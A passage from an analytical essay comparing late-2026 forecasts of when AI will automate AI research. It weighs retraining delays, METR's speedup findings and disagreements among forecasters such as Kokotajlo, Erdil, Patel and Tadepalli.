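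The date of automated coding was much less stable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reported that one setting, which controls whether growth in the time horizon speeds up, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has fewer assumptions because it doesn't separate research taste from engineering, so it can estimate when AI will automate research but not how fast progress will be afterwards.

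### Waiting for the next training run

A better training method doesn't improve a company's AI researchers until the company trains a model with it. Training a frontier model takes about three months. In the accelerating run above, the twentieth doubling of software efficiency takes only 16 days, so a model that took three months to train would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) argues that retraining would slow an acceleration without stopping it. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided it can spread the work across enough chips. Suppose that, without retraining, the pace of software progress would double after every five doublings of efficiency. If the company uses a sixth doubling to halve its training time, research and training both become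 twice as fast. Each doubling of the pace then requires six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

This means each doubling in the accelerating run takes about 9% less time than the last, instead of 10%. The doublings then converge on month 46 instead of month 40.

The delay is much longer if training runs are still slow when AI takes over research. Forethought built a simple model in which software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. This table shows how long the model takes to reach infinite efficiency:

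| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that an acceleration is unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies shorten their training runs first or find large gains that don't need a new model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added the training step to the AI Futures Model, which lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast progress.

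Companies can already make some gains without retraining a model from scratch. Most of the improvement from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, for example, probably came from training after pretraining. Better tools and cheaper ways to run a finished model can take effect even sooner. The time retraining takes is therefore a strong objection to an acceleration over a few weeks but a weak one to an acceleration over two years.

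### Why forecasts shortened in late 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to expect full automation sooner. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration would compound if faster progress brought better models sooner and those models made researchers faster still.

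Cotra's own argument gives one reason progress might not compound. As the easy improvements run out, researcher uplift has to keep rising just to maintain a doubled pace, and progress compounds only if uplift rises by more than that. One year of data from one company can't show whether the pace will keep rising or settle at the new level.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose to do its research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

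They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

All four methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz cites a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of that research is automated by the end of the year. But the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

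The February date also depends on simulations with extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues took METR's finding to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and they kept only the simulations that matched. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance by November. Selecting such unlikely runs is reasonable if the model is basically right and its settings were too cautious, but misleading if the model left something out. They couldn't firmly explain why the model had been wrong. When they also required the simulations to show a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

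If AI deserves only 44% of the credit, as Tadepalli's calculation implies, the figure to match is about 1.4 instead of 1.7, and the dates would be later.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, changed position for a different reason. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics, including a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, was a major influence on this change.

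Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and AI has shown little ability to find deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mostly care whether a method works. An AI system could make a lot of progress by persistently combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have invented the Transformer this way two years earlier.

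This argument makes a good case that AI research needs less original theory than mathematics does, but it is weaker on compute. A program can check a proof using very little compute, whereas a company has to train models to test a new design, so compute would still limit how quickly AI could find the combinations that work. Success in mathematics is evidence for a high δ in the equation above, but it provides little evidence about γ.

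### Where the forecasts disagree

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the estimates of idea production described earlier, sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software-only acceleration. This would require AI to keep improving its own software through many factors of ten, on a fixed supply of compute and real-world data, before progress faded. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. In the models above, Erdil's view corresponds to an r that is below 1 or soon falls below it.

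Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A 20% chance before 2029 and a median as late as 2040 make sense together if a software-only acceleration would bring full automation quickly, but without one, automation would depend on more chips, more data and slower improvements.

Others fall between these positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if companies don't slow down. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal isn't a probability estimate, and OpenAI could reach it with the help of rapidly growing compute, so it doesn't show that OpenAI expects progress to accelerate on fixed chips.

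In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes both the evidence for rapid automation and what would follow from it. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its compute for experiments than give up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up only 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of an older model. Google DeepMind's automation results look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's, but its new models have closed much of the public gap. Tadepalli sees this as a sign that AI's help with research isn't yet decisive.

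Tadepalli argues that even if AI automates AI research, it may not soon match experts in every other field. An AI researcher can run experiments on a company's own chips, but learning medicine or management may require data that can only be collected outside the company. The AI Futures Model treats general expertise as another milestone on the same path as superhuman AI research. METR's data can't test this assumption because they cover only AI development. Someone could therefore accept a high r, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and still expect expert-level AI in most fields to take much longer.

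Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. This could be true even if progress inside a company were very fast, since a hospital could take years to adopt a system that took months to develop.

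People could also slow the feedback loop itself, a possibility that Forethought's simulation rules out by assumption. Suppose a company stops for a two-week safety review after every doubling of software efficiency. In the accelerating run, this adds about 12% to the four months the first doubling takes and nearly doubles the time for the twentieth.
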